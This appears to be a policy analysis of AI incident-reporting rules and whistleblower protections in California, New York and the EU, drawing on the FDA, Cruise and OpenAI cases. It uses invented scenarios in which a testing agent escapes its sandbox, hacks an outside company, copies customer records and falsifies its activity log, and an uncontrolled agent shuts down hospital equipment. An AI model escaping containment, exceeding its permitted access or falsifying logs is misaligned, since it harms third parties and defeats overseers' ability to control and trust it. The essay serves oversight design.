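Suppose a large developer is testing how well an agent can break into computers. The agent runs on an unreleased frontier model, in an isolated environment with practice targets. It finds a flaw in the isolation, reaches the internet, guesses a password at an outside company and copies 2,000 customer records. The developer notices the next day and shuts the agent down. Nobody is hurt, and the outside company spends $300,000 on repairs.

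In California, only deception could make this incident reportable, because the weights are untouched, nobody was injured, and the damage is 0.03% of the $1 billion threshold. If the agent just used the route it found, the developer can argue that the agent deceived nobody. That argument is weaker if the agent also falsified its activity log. Read literally, the exclusion for tests of deception does not apply, because this test was meant to elicit hacking.

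The developer could still deny that the event demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena analysed the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by OpenAI's agents, and thought this condition was the hardest to satisfy. Losses were limited and nobody was injured, so they considered the breach far removed from the mass harm described in the statute. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that California's emergency office also concluded that the breach fell below the threshold.

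One can reasonably argue that the event must be reported, because autonomous cyberattacks and evasion of control are both on the statute's list of routes to catastrophe and the agent in the example did both on a small scale. But the definition requires an increase over the earlier risk, so if previous tests had already shown that the model could do this, the developer can say that the event did not add to it. A company with alarming test results therefore has a better excuse for not reporting than one taken by surprise.

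From January 2027 the answer in New York will be much the same. In both states, large developers must regularly submit summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use, and the event could still reach the authorities that way. However, developers only have to summarise assessments they have made. Arnold and Llerena warn that if disclosure is tied to assessments with no minimum requirements, companies have a reason to skip the assessments or do them badly.

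The EU Code comes closest to covering the event, as a serious cybersecurity breach. Copying customer records may also breach data-protection duties, which protect a fundamental right. The developer could reply that the breach was not serious, or that the Code's category concerns breaches of the developer's own security, since the example Kodama and Chen give is the theft of weights. It could also point to the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. That argument may fail because the Code also requires developers to manage risks during development, and it would be unavailable if the agent ran on a model already on sale.

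Although an agent has broken into a stranger's computer, a competent lawyer could advise the developer that it need not report the incident in any of the three jurisdictions. The lawyer might be right, so not reporting it would not by itself prove that the developer was gaming the rules.

### When the overseer grants the exemption

A trigger can also fail because the overseer narrows it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires medical device makers to report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions individually, and it publishes the reports in its MAUDE database. In 1997 it began the Alternative Summary Reporting programme, which let manufacturers of some devices apply for an exemption and send periodic summaries instead. The FDA reasoned that individual reports of familiar problems added little to what it knew. The summaries went into an internal database that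 doctors and the public could not search.

In March 2019 the journalist Christina Jewett reported for Kaiser Health News that at least 1.1 million incidents had gone into the FDA's internal database since 2016. Surgical staplers were the clearest example. In 2016 the public database received 84 reports of stapler injuries or malfunctions, while the internal one received nearly 10,000 reports of malfunctions. The FDA ended the programme in June 2019 and released its records, which covered about 5.7 million incidents over two decades.

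The manufacturers had permission and the FDA received their summaries, so these figures do not show that they deceived the agency. But the exemption kept the information from surgeons, hospitals and researchers, who might have noticed a pattern and raised an alarm. That left the FDA's judgement about which problems were familiar as the only check on whether those problems were getting worse.

California and New York will also keep incident reports confidential and publish only anonymised, aggregated information each year. Confidentiality makes a company more willing to file, as the inequality for reporting showed. But it also prevents outsiders from noticing when the overseer has misread a series of reports, so the annual summaries would be more useful if they listed the number of events of each type and every exemption in force.

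### Widening the trigger without asking for everything

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, offer a framework for choosing among the alternatives. They drew it from the research literature and from nine American industries, including nuclear power, aviation, pharmaceuticals and dams. It has seven dimensions:

| Dimension | Options |
|---|---|
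| Policy goal | Learning about safety, or accountability for harm |
| Who submits and receives reports | Users, victims, employees, companies, outside organisations, governments |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security |
| How far the risk has materialised | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm event |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory |
| Reporter's identity | Open, confidential or anonymous |
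| What follows a report | Sharing information, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action |

A trigger specifies which type of incident must be reported and how far the risk must have progressed. In the invented case, the flaw in the sealed environment is a hazard, and placing an agent there creates a situation. If the developer had stopped the agent when it reached the internet, the incident would have been a near miss. Because the agent copied the customer records, it was a harm event, though a small one. Most of the American definition applies only to severe harm events.

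Adding a tier for near misses would bring in earlier warnings. Wei and Heim found that systems rarely combine learning and accountability successfully, because people who expect a fine are less willing to volunteer information. A near-miss tier would therefore work better as a separate channel, with its own confidentiality rules and no penalty for the event itself. Deciding what might have happened is difficult, and a company can call almost any failure harmless by saying that another safeguard would have worked.

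Objective triggers reduce that difficulty. A law could require a notice whenever a model enters a computer system that neither the developer nor the test's organisers control, without the owner's permission. The owner's logs could confirm the entry, and nobody would need to decide whether the model meant to deceive. Arnold and Llerena similarly argue that deception and loss of control should be sufficient but not necessary for a report. They would also require reports of unexpected events and of events that reveal safety failures or advanced capabilities in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. However, a company could avoid reporting an "unexpected" event by saying afterwards that it had expected it.

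Aviation offers some evidence that events get reported when they are easy to recognise. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that the US aviation authority's systems capture 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. These collisions are fairly easy to recognise, but they are also rarely anyone's fault, so the figure probably overstates how well an objective trigger would work where a report embarrasses the company that files it.

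OpenAI itself has proposed a more factual test. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company wants developers to monitor models under training or evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. That test would cover the invented event without requiring injury or deception. But the proposal, as Engadget quotes it, concerns monitoring, which helps an overseer only if developers must also report what they find.

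Another remedy is to make companies keep a log of events they judged not reportable, with the facts and their reasons. European data-protection law already requires organisations to document every breach of personal data, including those they don't have to report, and the FDA requires device makers to keep records of how they decided whether an event was reportable. A log exposes all four ways of avoiding a trigger, because each leaves a dated explanation that an inspector can compare with others. If 20 of a log's 400 entries were wrongly classified, an inspector who checked 40 at random would have about an 88% chance of finding at least one of the errors. The method fails if the company never enters the event, and lawyers who fear a lawsuit may make the explanations uninformative.

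Finally, the company could send a short statement of facts and let the overseer classify the event. This takes away the company's power to interpret the trigger, though the company still chooses which facts to send. The overseer would also need staff who understand the technology. The FDA's exemptions are a warning that an overseer may have its own reasons to want fewer cases. To guard against this, the overseer could be allowed to raise an event's category freely but required to publish its reasons for lowering it.

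### The case for a narrow trigger

Every report takes time from the engineers dealing with the problem, and a wide trigger could overwhelm a small state office with trivial events. A spokesperson for California's emergency office told Mission Local that SB 53 was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. Narrow triggers are also easier to obey, and a company that knows exactly what to report has less excuse for missing it. Reports can also create risks, since a description of an unrepaired software flaw would help an attacker who stole it, and details of a model's training could be valuable to a rival.

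These arguments apply more to the length of a report than to the number of events that must be reported. Arnold and Llerena point out that a law that requires little information about most events can cover more of them, and reserve long disclosures for the most serious. A notice that an agent entered an outside system need not explain how the model works or how to repeat the attack. The company could send a fuller report once it has repaired the flaw. Both states keep reports confidential, which protects trade secrets from competitors but not from someone who breaks into the state's computers.

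The more serious objection to a wide trigger for AI incidents is that it could produce too many trivial reports. Companies that disclosed violations to the US Environmental Protection Agency mostly disclosed paperwork failures, and the same could happen here. Arnold and Llerena would let regulators adjust the categories over time and stop collecting events that are already well understood. That is sensible, but the FDA used similar reasoning to exempt familiar device problems. An exemption would keep most of its benefit and carry less risk if it expired after a year unless the overseer renewed it, and ended sooner if the number of events rose sharply.

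On balance, it seems better to require a short factual notice for a wide range of events, a full report for severe ones and a log of the rest than to use California's single narrow trigger. This would catch the invented event with little effort, and it would leave a record if the company tried to explain the event away. Nobody has yet tested this combination on AI developers, so the number of notices it would produce is unknown.

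*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a guide to implementing SB 53, lists getting sufficient information on serious incidents among the tasks California still faces. The state has no built-in way to revisit the reporting trigger. The yearly review of definitions covers "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but not "critical safety incident" (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, a copy of the enacted text). New York's new oversight office has more freedom because it may consider additional reporting requirements by regulation. A developer might challenge a rule that went well beyond the statute's four kinds of incident, but New York could try a wider trigger without a new law.

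## Setting the deadline and the contents of a report

Once a company accepts that an event meets the trigger, it still chooses when to send the report and what to put in it, within the designer's limits. A deadline has a length and a starting point. The starting point can matter as much as the length, and the company often has more control over it. Comparisons of the American laws tend to stress the length, however. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), for instance, contrasts New York's 72 hours with California's 15 days.

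### What starts the clock

A reporting deadline can run from when the event happens, when the company discovers it, or when the company concludes that it is reportable. The current rules use several variants of the last two.

| Rule | What starts the clock | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Discovering the critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
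| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Determining that an incident has occurred, or learning enough to reasonably believe so | 72 hours; 24 hours from discovering an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| EU Code of Practice, for general-purpose models | Becoming aware that the model was involved | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm |
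| EU AI Act, Article 73, for high-risk systems | Establishing a causal link or its reasonable likelihood, with an outer limit counted from awareness of the incident | Immediately, and within 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise |

The American rules come from the text of SB 53 on the legal database Counsel Stack and from the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026). The European ones come from the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) and the EU AI Act's *Article 73*, which covers AI systems used in sensitive areas such as employment and credit.

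It is unclear how much Article 73 currently requires. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* (2026) lists the article's reporting duties as in force since 2 August 2026. But National Law Review reports that the EU has postponed many obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems to December 2027, so a provider could argue that it has nothing to report until then.

California's SB 53 starts the deadline when a company discovers an incident. An article on Mondaq for companies' senior lawyers lists "discover" among the terms the law does not define, and advises companies to write their own definitions. A company that follows this advice chooses when its deadline starts. It could decide that it has discovered an incident when an engineer sees an alarming log, or only when its lawyers finish their analysis.

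In an invented case set in 2027, a developer loses control of an agent running on its frontier model. On 1 March the agent shuts down equipment at a hospital and a patient dies. The hospital restores the equipment that day, so no danger remains. On 10 March the hospital tells the developer that its model was involved. By 18 March the developer's engineers have read enough of the agent's logs to reasonably believe that the loss of control caused the death. On 30 March a committee formally decides that the event was a critical safety incident.

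| Starting point | Date | Due under a 72-hour rule | Due under a 15-day rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The event | 1 March | 4 March | 16 March |
| Awareness of the model's involvement | 10 March | 13 March | 25 March |
| Reasonable belief | 18 March | 21 March | 2 April |
| Formal decision | 30 March | 2 April | 14 April |

A 72-hour deadline counted from the committee's decision falls on the same day as a 15-day deadline counted from the engineers' reasonable belief. Under the actual rules, the EU Code requires a first report by 20 March, ten days after the developer learned of its model's involvement, and New York requires one by 21 March. California's deadline could be 25 March, 2 April or 14 April, depending on what "discovering" means.

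Starting the clock when the incident happens would remove this uncertainty but create a worse problem. A company that found an incident on day 40 would already have missed the deadline, so reporting it would mean admitting a violation. That would discourage the company from reporting just when the overseer most wants it to.

### How a discovery clock can reward weak monitoring

Suppose developers must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, and two developers have the same kind of incident on the same day. One monitors its models closely, notices after two days and must report by day 17. The other notices after 60 days and must report by day 75. If both planned to launch a product on day 30, only the careful developer has to tell the overseer before the launch. The other has still complied with the deadline, and has saved money on monitoring.

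One remedy is to require organisations to look for incidents. Signatories of the EU Code must review police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases for signs of serious incidents. Article 73 instead counts the deadline from the day that either the provider or, where applicable, the organisation using the system becomes aware of the incident. The deadline can therefore start even if the provider pays little attention to its customers.

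A designer could also count the deadline from when a reasonably careful company would have discovered the event. That would remove the reward for not looking, although the company and the overseer would then argue about what reasonable care required. Such arguments would be easier to settle if companies had set detection targets in advance. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies set targets for the average time to detection, with consequences such as an external audit for missing them. The paper's report template has separate fields for the date an incident started and the date someone detected it, so an overseer could compare the gap across companies.

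A long gap between an incident and its discovery does not prove neglect, because some harms build up slowly or affect people outside the company's view. Automated monitoring also misses many incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. A company that treated only automated alerts as discovery could therefore leave many incidents without a reporting deadline.

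The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has a Standing General Order that requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving soon after they receive notice of them. In August 2025 NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla because many of the company's reports concerned crashes that had happened several months or more earlier. Most of those reports had been due within one or five days of Tesla receiving notice. Tesla attributed the delay to a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed. NHTSA set out to examine the cause and extent of the delays, and whether any reports were still missing.

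Tesla's explanation is plausible, since a software fault could easily hold back many reports at once. Investigators could test it by checking when crash data reached Tesla's servers and when an employee first opened it. If the data arrived promptly and employees read it, the fault does not explain the delay. Opening an audit is not a finding of wrongdoing, and it is unclear whether NHTSA has since closed it or reached a conclusion. The case therefore shows that reports were late, but not that Tesla delayed them deliberately.

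### Choosing a convenient day

California's deadline of "within 15 days" lets a company hold a finished report until the last day. Article 73 leaves less room to delay, because the provider must report immediately after establishing a likely causal link, with 15 days as the outer limit. A final draft dated well before the filing, or a record of almost always filing on the last day, would be evidence that a company is waiting.

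There is some evidence that companies time their announcements of bad news. In *Data Breach Announcements and Stock Market Reactions*, Foerderer and Schuetz (2022) found a pattern consistent with listed US companies announcing data breaches on busy news days, when investors are paying attention to other things. The pattern comes from many companies taken together, so it does not show why any one company chose its date.

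An overseer would struggle to find the same pattern at a single AI developer. Suppose one day in five is a busy news day. If a company made 20 announcements, 10 or more would fall on busy days by chance only about once in 400 times. But if a developer had two incidents in a year, both would fall on busy days by chance 4% of the time, and two cases are too few to learn much from.

News coverage also matters less when reports stay confidential, as they do in California and New York. A developer in those states has more reason to wait for a product launch, a round of investment or a vote on a new law. An overseer could compare filing dates with a calendar of these events, but shortening the time allowed between discovery and the first notice would do more good, because it leaves the developer fewer days to choose from.

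### What Cruise left out

A report filed promptly can still mislead. The clearest proven case among developers of automated systems comes from Cruise, the self-driving car company owned mainly by General Motors.

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked but hit her, and she fell underneath it. According to the American Association for Justice's *NHTSA, automated driving systems manufacturer Cruise agree to consent order* (2024), the car stopped and then moved again, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres).

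NHTSA's order required a report within one calendar day of notice and another after ten days. According to the Products Liability Law Reporter, Cruise filed both, but neither disclosed that its car had dragged a person. Without that fact, the reports described a car caught up in a collision that another driver had started. The dragging changed what the regulator needed to do, because it meant that Cruise's software could set a car in motion with a person trapped beneath it, and any other Cruise car running the same software might have done the same.

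The omission was discovered because the car had recorded video and more than one agency was asking questions. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said in October 2023 that it had learned of the second movement from another government agency. Cruise replied that it had shown the department the full video soon after the crash. In November Cruise filed an updated report with NHTSA that disclosed the dragging.

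In January 2024, Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, reported on the company's meetings with regulators. It found that Cruise staff had intended to play the video and let regulators see for themselves what had happened, but internet problems interfered with playback and the staff did not point out the dragging. The firm said the evidence it had reviewed did not establish an intention to mislead.

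Federal prosecutors, however, later charged Cruise with giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California) reports that Cruise agreed to pay $500,000 to resolve the charge through a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors suspend a charge as long as the company meets certain conditions. The agreement runs for three years (Claims Journal, 2024). Cruise's admission establishes that this was concealment rather than a gap in the rules, which the law firm's findings alone would not have done.

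NHTSA had already reached its own settlement with Cruise. Under NHTSA's *Consent Order*, Cruise paid a civil penalty of $1.5 million and stated that it had reviewed all its earlier crash reports and amended four as a result. Motor Authority (2024) reports that the order lasts two years, with an option for a third, and requires quarterly meetings. Cruise must also submit a plan to improve its compliance.

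The two federal penalties totalled $2 million, and Cruise's other losses were probably much larger. An Associated Press story in Newsday reports that California revoked the company's licence to carry passengers in driverless cars, that Cruise suspended driverless operations nationwide, and that it recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software. Some of this would have happened even if Cruise had reported the crash fully, so we cannot tell how much of the loss the omission caused.

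### What the reporting forms require

California and New York require their reporting forms to include the same four items: the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short plain statement describing it, and whether it was associated with the developer's internal use of a model. A developer could complete such a form accurately and still leave out the most important fact, because the developer chooses where the short statement ends. For example, a statement about the Cruise crash could have covered only the events up to the car's first stop.

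The EU Code requires more. In the first report, the company must give the start and end dates, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model involved, the evidence of the model's involvement and the company's response. It must also include any action it recommends that the authorities take. An analysis of root causes and any related patterns, including data on near misses, can follow. If the company lacks any information, it must say so in the report.

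Even these fields leave some discretion. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the European Commission's template does not formally define "end date", so it could mean the day someone fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. A company that wanted an incident to look brief would choose the earlier date. In their own template, Sidhu and colleagues define the end as the moment when the system returned to normal functioning, and they ask the reporter to mark each date as known, estimated or unknown.

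Redaction removes information more openly, but the reader still cannot judge whether the hidden text matters. In New York, developers may redact the safety documents they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law. They must describe and justify the redactions where possible and keep the unredacted information for five years, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The same rule would suit incident reports if an inspector could ask to see the full text. An overseer might then notice if a company's redactions always covered the same subject, such as how long its staff had known about a fault.

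### Making omissions harder

The most useful remedy is probably a short first notice followed by mandatory updates, because it removes a company's excuse for waiting until it understands everything. Article 73 expressly allows an incomplete first report. The EU Code requires an update at least every four weeks while an incident is unresolved, and a final report within 60 days after it is resolved.

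In California and New York, by contrast, a developer that learns more after filing "may" send an amended report. Neither state's reporting section requires a correction, even if the new facts make the first report misleading. Changing "may" to "must" would be an easy fix.

The European schedule lets the company be the first to judge when the 60 days begin. They start when the incident is resolved, which under the Code means the company has adopted measures to repair the harm, if possible, and to assess and reduce the risk. The company could declare an incident resolved early to end the updates, or leave it open for a year to postpone the full analysis of root causes. A fixed outer limit, such as a final report within six months unless the overseer grants more time, would prevent the delay.

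**Fixed questions.** A yes-or-no question is harder to evade than a request for a description. If NHTSA had asked on its form whether the vehicle moved after the first impact, Cruise would have had to disclose the movement, answer falsely or leave a visible blank. For an incident involving an AI agent, the overseer could ask whether the agent reached any system outside the test environment, whether it altered any logs, and whether the behaviour continued after staff first tried to stop it. Fixed questions also make intent to deceive easier to prove, because a false answer is harder to explain away than a short narrative. Designers cannot foresee every important fact, so the form still needs an open question about anything else that would affect the overseer's response.

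A company's account is easier to check if the underlying data survives. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that early signs of an incident are often scattered, and that companies may lose or overwrite them before anyone realises what happened. The EU Code therefore requires signatories to keep their incident documentation for at least five years. Under Article 73, a provider must tell the authorities before altering a system in ways that could affect a later investigation of the causes.

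Sidhu and colleagues add that logs should reveal any unauthorised change. For example, the company could send the overseer a cryptographic hash of its logs with the first notice. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing even one character of the file changes the code. The overseer could then detect later editing without storing the logs itself. This method cannot reveal anything that the company deleted before computing the hash or never recorded. Detailed logs also contain users' private data, so keeping more of them creates a privacy risk.

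**A named officer.** The Mondaq article advises companies to make a single executive responsible for compliance and the accuracy of reports. A law could go further and require that person to certify that a report omits nothing important, as American chief executives must certify their companies' financial statements. This makes it harder for people to claim that they thought someone else had mentioned a missing fact. But an officer who faces punishment for a false certificate may prefer not to learn awkward details. The certificate should therefore name the people who investigated the event and confirm that they have read the final report. An engineer who notices that a crucial fact is missing can then object, and the overseer knows whom to interview.

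**Penalties for omission** need to reflect what a company gains by leaving something out. Suppose an omission would earn a company $10 million by keeping a product on sale, and the company thinks there is a 40% chance that someone will expose it. The penalty alone would have to exceed $25 million to make the omission unprofitable. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, and Morrison Foerster gives New York's as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

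It is also unclear when an incomplete report counts as a violation in California. The penalty clause, as Kodama and Chen quote it, covers a large developer that "fails to report an incident as required". A developer could argue that its short statement met the requirements. The law could settle this by making it a separate offence to knowingly omit a material fact, defined as one that could reasonably change what the overseer did next. Requiring a company that commits this offence to re-examine its earlier reports, as Cruise did, would add to the penalty and might uncover other missing facts.

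### When an early report proves wrong

The shorter the deadline, the less a company knows when it files. Engineers may blame the wrong model, overestimate the damage or mistake a harmless fault for an attack. An overseer that acts on such a mistake may order the wrong remedy or warn the wrong people. Staff who are writing the report also have less time to contain the problem, and lawyers may worry that someone will quote an early guess against the company in court.

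Whoever sets the deadline has to weigh these costs against the value of the warning. Suppose one early notice in five describes a real incident, and each false alarm costs the company and the overseer a total of $20,000 in staff time. There are then four false alarms, costing $80,000, for each real incident, so early notice is worthwhile if learning of a real incident sooner is worth more than $80,000. It almost certainly is when an agent is still active in someone else's computers. If the incident is over and cannot recur, waiting two weeks for an accurate account may be better. The EU Code partly reflects this by allowing two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and 15 days for harm to property.

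A designer can protect companies from penalties for honest errors that they correct promptly. Marking each fact as known, estimated or unknown also helps, because it shows the overseer which parts of the account are likely to change. However, a cautious lawyer could game this by marking almost everything "unknown" and meeting the deadline with a nearly empty report. A company should therefore lose its protection for honest error if preserved logs and messages show that an engineer had established a fact before the company marked it "unknown".

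## Protecting the employee channel from the employer

A company chooses the wording of every report it files about itself. An employee who knows what a report leaves out, or that the company never filed one, can tell an authority directly. An overseer may have no other way to learn of an omission that left no trace outside the company. But the company wrote the employee's contract, usually runs the office where she would first complain, and decides whether she keeps her job.

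Suppose an engineer in San Francisco discovers that an AI agent falsified its activity log during a hacking test, and that her employer, a large frontier developer, has not reported it to the state. Before she contacts an authority, she will probably reread her contract, check whether the law protects her, complain internally and wait for an investigation. The employer can stop or reshape her concern at each of these steps, and can punish her afterwards.

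### Contracts that forbid disclosure

Technology companies often require employees to sign nondisclosure agreements, which forbid them to share confidential information outside the company. The best-known dispute over such terms in AI concerned OpenAI. In 2024 it emerged that the company had made departing employees sign broad nondisclosure and non-disparagement terms or give up equity they had already earned, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*. The terms would have barred them from ever criticising OpenAI, even on the basis of public facts.

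William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, told a Senate hearing that September that the agreement also forbade people to say they had signed it. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025), an investigation for the San Francisco Public Press, quotes his testimony. When such agreements are secret, an overseer who hears nothing from former staff cannot tell whether they have nothing to report or have signed away the right to report it.

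Current and former employees published an open letter calling for a "right to warn" about AI. Their lawyers also wrote to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), arguing that OpenAI's nondisclosure agreements broke several securities laws and an SEC rule that such agreements must let staff report securities violations to the agency. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* recounts that the dispute made headlines in July 2024 because the agreements appeared to require staff to get permission before raising concerns with regulators.

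OpenAI apologised for the exit terms and promised to remove them from future contracts. It insisted that its policy was never meant to bar disclosures to regulators, and it published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024. The apology shows that the terms existed and that the company could not defend them. There is no proof that OpenAI meant to keep safety problems from regulators, and it is unclear whether the SEC reached a conclusion. The Institute for Law & AI points out that a company with no such aim may still adopt very broad terms out of caution.

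Courts sometimes refuse to enforce these agreements against genuine whistleblowers, but an employee has to decide whether to speak before she knows if a court will enforce hers. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) cites self-reported data that put median pay for engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, 44% to 57% of it in equity. Four years of that equity would be worth roughly $1 million to $1.3 million. For an engineer who saw a one-in-ten chance of losing it by speaking, the expected loss would be roughly $100,000 to $130,000, before counting her salary or legal fees.

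Employers need some secrecy. If a law protected every disclosure about frontier models, a company could obtain a rival's model weights by hiring someone with access to them, and a public account of a dangerous capability could help others reproduce it. US law already has a compromise in the Defend Trade Secrets Act, which since 2016 has shielded people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The engineer could therefore show officials the falsified log if she suspected her employer had broken SB 53, but the Act would not shield her if the log revealed a serious danger that no law forbade.

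Ganz and Koch recommend that whistleblower rights override confidentiality agreements and clauses that force employees into private arbitration. Meta used an arbitration clause to stop Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director, from promoting her book about the company. An overseer could also require developers to file their standard employment and exit agreements, because a gagging clause, unlike most ways of gaming a channel, is easy to detect once someone outside the company can read it.

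### Whom the law protects, and for which reports

California's general whistleblowing law forbids employers from retaliating against any employee who reports what she reasonably believes to be a violation of law. She can report to a government agency, to someone with authority over her, or to a colleague who can investigate or correct the violation. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* lists several violations that SB 53 added. Any employee can now report that a developer failed to disclose a critical safety incident, or that a large developer made a materially false statement about catastrophic risk or broke its own published safety framework.

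This gives developers a reason to tell staff which incidents they have reported, because an employee who does not know about a report may complain that none was made.

For dangers that break no law, SB 53 protects a smaller group, "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. To be protected, they must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. The threshold for catastrophic risk is the same high one that applies to company reports.

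California's narrow trigger therefore weakens the engineer's position as well as the state's. If the falsified log did not demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk, the company owed no report and broke no law. To be protected, she needs only reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law, but a court would judge her belief long after she had acted on it. If she relies on the danger itself rather than a violation, she may first have to show that she is a covered employee.

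The Institute for Law & AI thinks courts may have to decide which employees the provisions cover. The provisions define a critical safety incident slightly more widely than the company reporting rules do, since they include unauthorised access to model weights that causes loss of property. On a broad reading, anyone who works on information security is covered because they are responsible for addressing the risk of such access. A narrow reading covers only the few people on a safety team who deal with catastrophic risk. A company could exploit this uncertainty by leaving risk out of job descriptions. An overseer could detect this by comparing the descriptions with the names on risk assessments and incident logs.

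The bill protected more people until the last weeks of the legislative session. In July 2025 the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) described it as protecting employees and contractors of large developers. Winshell found that early drafts also covered board members and corporate officers, and that amendments between 2 and 5 September 2025 confined the protection to employees in safety roles. Excluding contractors matters because AI companies often have more contractors than employees, and use them for safety testing.

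Winshell could not establish who had asked for the changes. Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote the bill, said he could not recall the details, and the legislature withheld records of direct communication with his office. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, said that AI companies had pressed Wiener's team about trade secrets and bad publicity. He added that if too many people qualified for protection, more of them might use it unfairly.

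At least one change between drafts favoured employees. An earlier version protected reports only of risks to more than 100 people, and the final law lowered that number to 50. SB 53 protects a covered employee who reports a catastrophic danger before harm occurs, so the San Francisco Public Press overstates the problem when it lists the law as offering no protection until then. She needs only reasonable cause, which is a much lower standard than proof. But SB 53 does not protect her if she foresees 20 deaths and no violation of law. By contrast, federal laws for aviation, motor vehicles and railways protect employees and contractors who report any safety hazard.

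| Law | Whom it protects | Which reports |
|---|---|---|
| California's general law | Employees | Suspected violations of any law |
| SB 53 | Covered employees | Also dangers from a catastrophic risk that break no law |
| New York's general law | Employees and contractors | Violations of law, and substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Employees, contractors, job applicants and others with a working link to the organisation | Breaches of EU law in listed fields |
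| Proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Employees and contractors | Violations of federal law involving AI, and substantial and specific dangers to public safety, public health or national security |

The EU set its Whistleblower Directive to cover breaches of the AI Act from 2 August 2026. The European AI Office opened its online reporting tool in November 2025, so for about eight months employees could use the tool but could claim protection only if their concern fell under some other EU rule. The Directive protects only reports of breaches, and a new kind of danger may not breach any rule. Penalties for retaliation also differ between countries because national laws put the Directive into effect.

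Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the federal bill in May 2025 with some support from both parties. It would extend protection to AI workers outside California and New York, and to dangers well below SB 53's threshold. In December 2025, Transformer wrote that new federal protections were unlikely in the short term because the Trump administration was focused on stopping states from regulating AI. It is unclear whether Congress has advanced the bill since then.

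Lawmakers have also considered tying protection to a company's own rules. A draft of the report that Governor Newsom commissioned on frontier AI appeared to suggest protecting employees who disclosed risky conduct if it violated company policy. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, objected that this would discourage companies from adopting strong policies. Suppose one developer promises to halt a test whenever an agent leaves its isolated environment, and another promises only to act responsibly. If an agent got out at both companies and both carried on testing, only the first company's employees could safely report it, so the second company would benefit from having promised less.

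SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and any employee can report a violation of it. Developers can't avoid this duty by publishing nothing, but they still have some reason to word the framework vaguely, because a vague framework is harder to break. Bullock and Arnold recommend protecting anyone who reasonably believes they are reporting a substantial and specific danger, whatever the company has promised.

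### Internal channels and the people who run them

California lets the engineer complain internally or go straight to an authority. Employers have good reasons to prefer that she start internally. A manager can stop a faulty test the same day, the company's secrets stay in the company, and an engineer who has misread a log can find out before anyone opens a case. But managers also have doubts about formal internal channels. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, describe fears that anonymous reports will replace conversations with managers, that underperforming employees will complain to gain legal protection before they lose their jobs, and that opponents in a lawsuit will demand the records.

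An internal complaint also warns the company, which can then fix the problem, or restrict access to the logs, prepare a defence and work out who complained. If a company's policy told staff to wait 60 days for an answer before going elsewhere, an authority would hear about the problem two months later. The California Senate Judiciary Committee notes that the state's general law already forbids employers to adopt rules that prevent employees from reporting violations to the government. A policy that merely encourages staff to report internally first is harder to challenge, and a nervous employee may read it as an order.

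When a covered employee uses the anonymous internal channel that SB 53 requires, the company must update her every month and brief its board every quarter. But the law requires only a "reasonable" process and does not specify who should run it. According to Transformer, OpenAI's channels run through its legal team, and the same lawyers would defend the company if the complaint became a case. Their duty is to the company, so an engineer who tells them about the log may be helping them prepare that defence.

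Anonymous reporting may also fail to hide who complained. If only four people had access to a falsified log, the company can narrow an anonymous complaint about it to those four, and the Institute for Law & AI notes that SB 53 does not explicitly forbid the company from finding out which of them made it. The law also lets an employee use the channel if she acts in good faith, but protects her from retaliation only if she had reasonable cause for her belief. An employee who reported in good faith but without reasonable cause could therefore lose her anonymity and have no claim under SB 53 if the company punished her.

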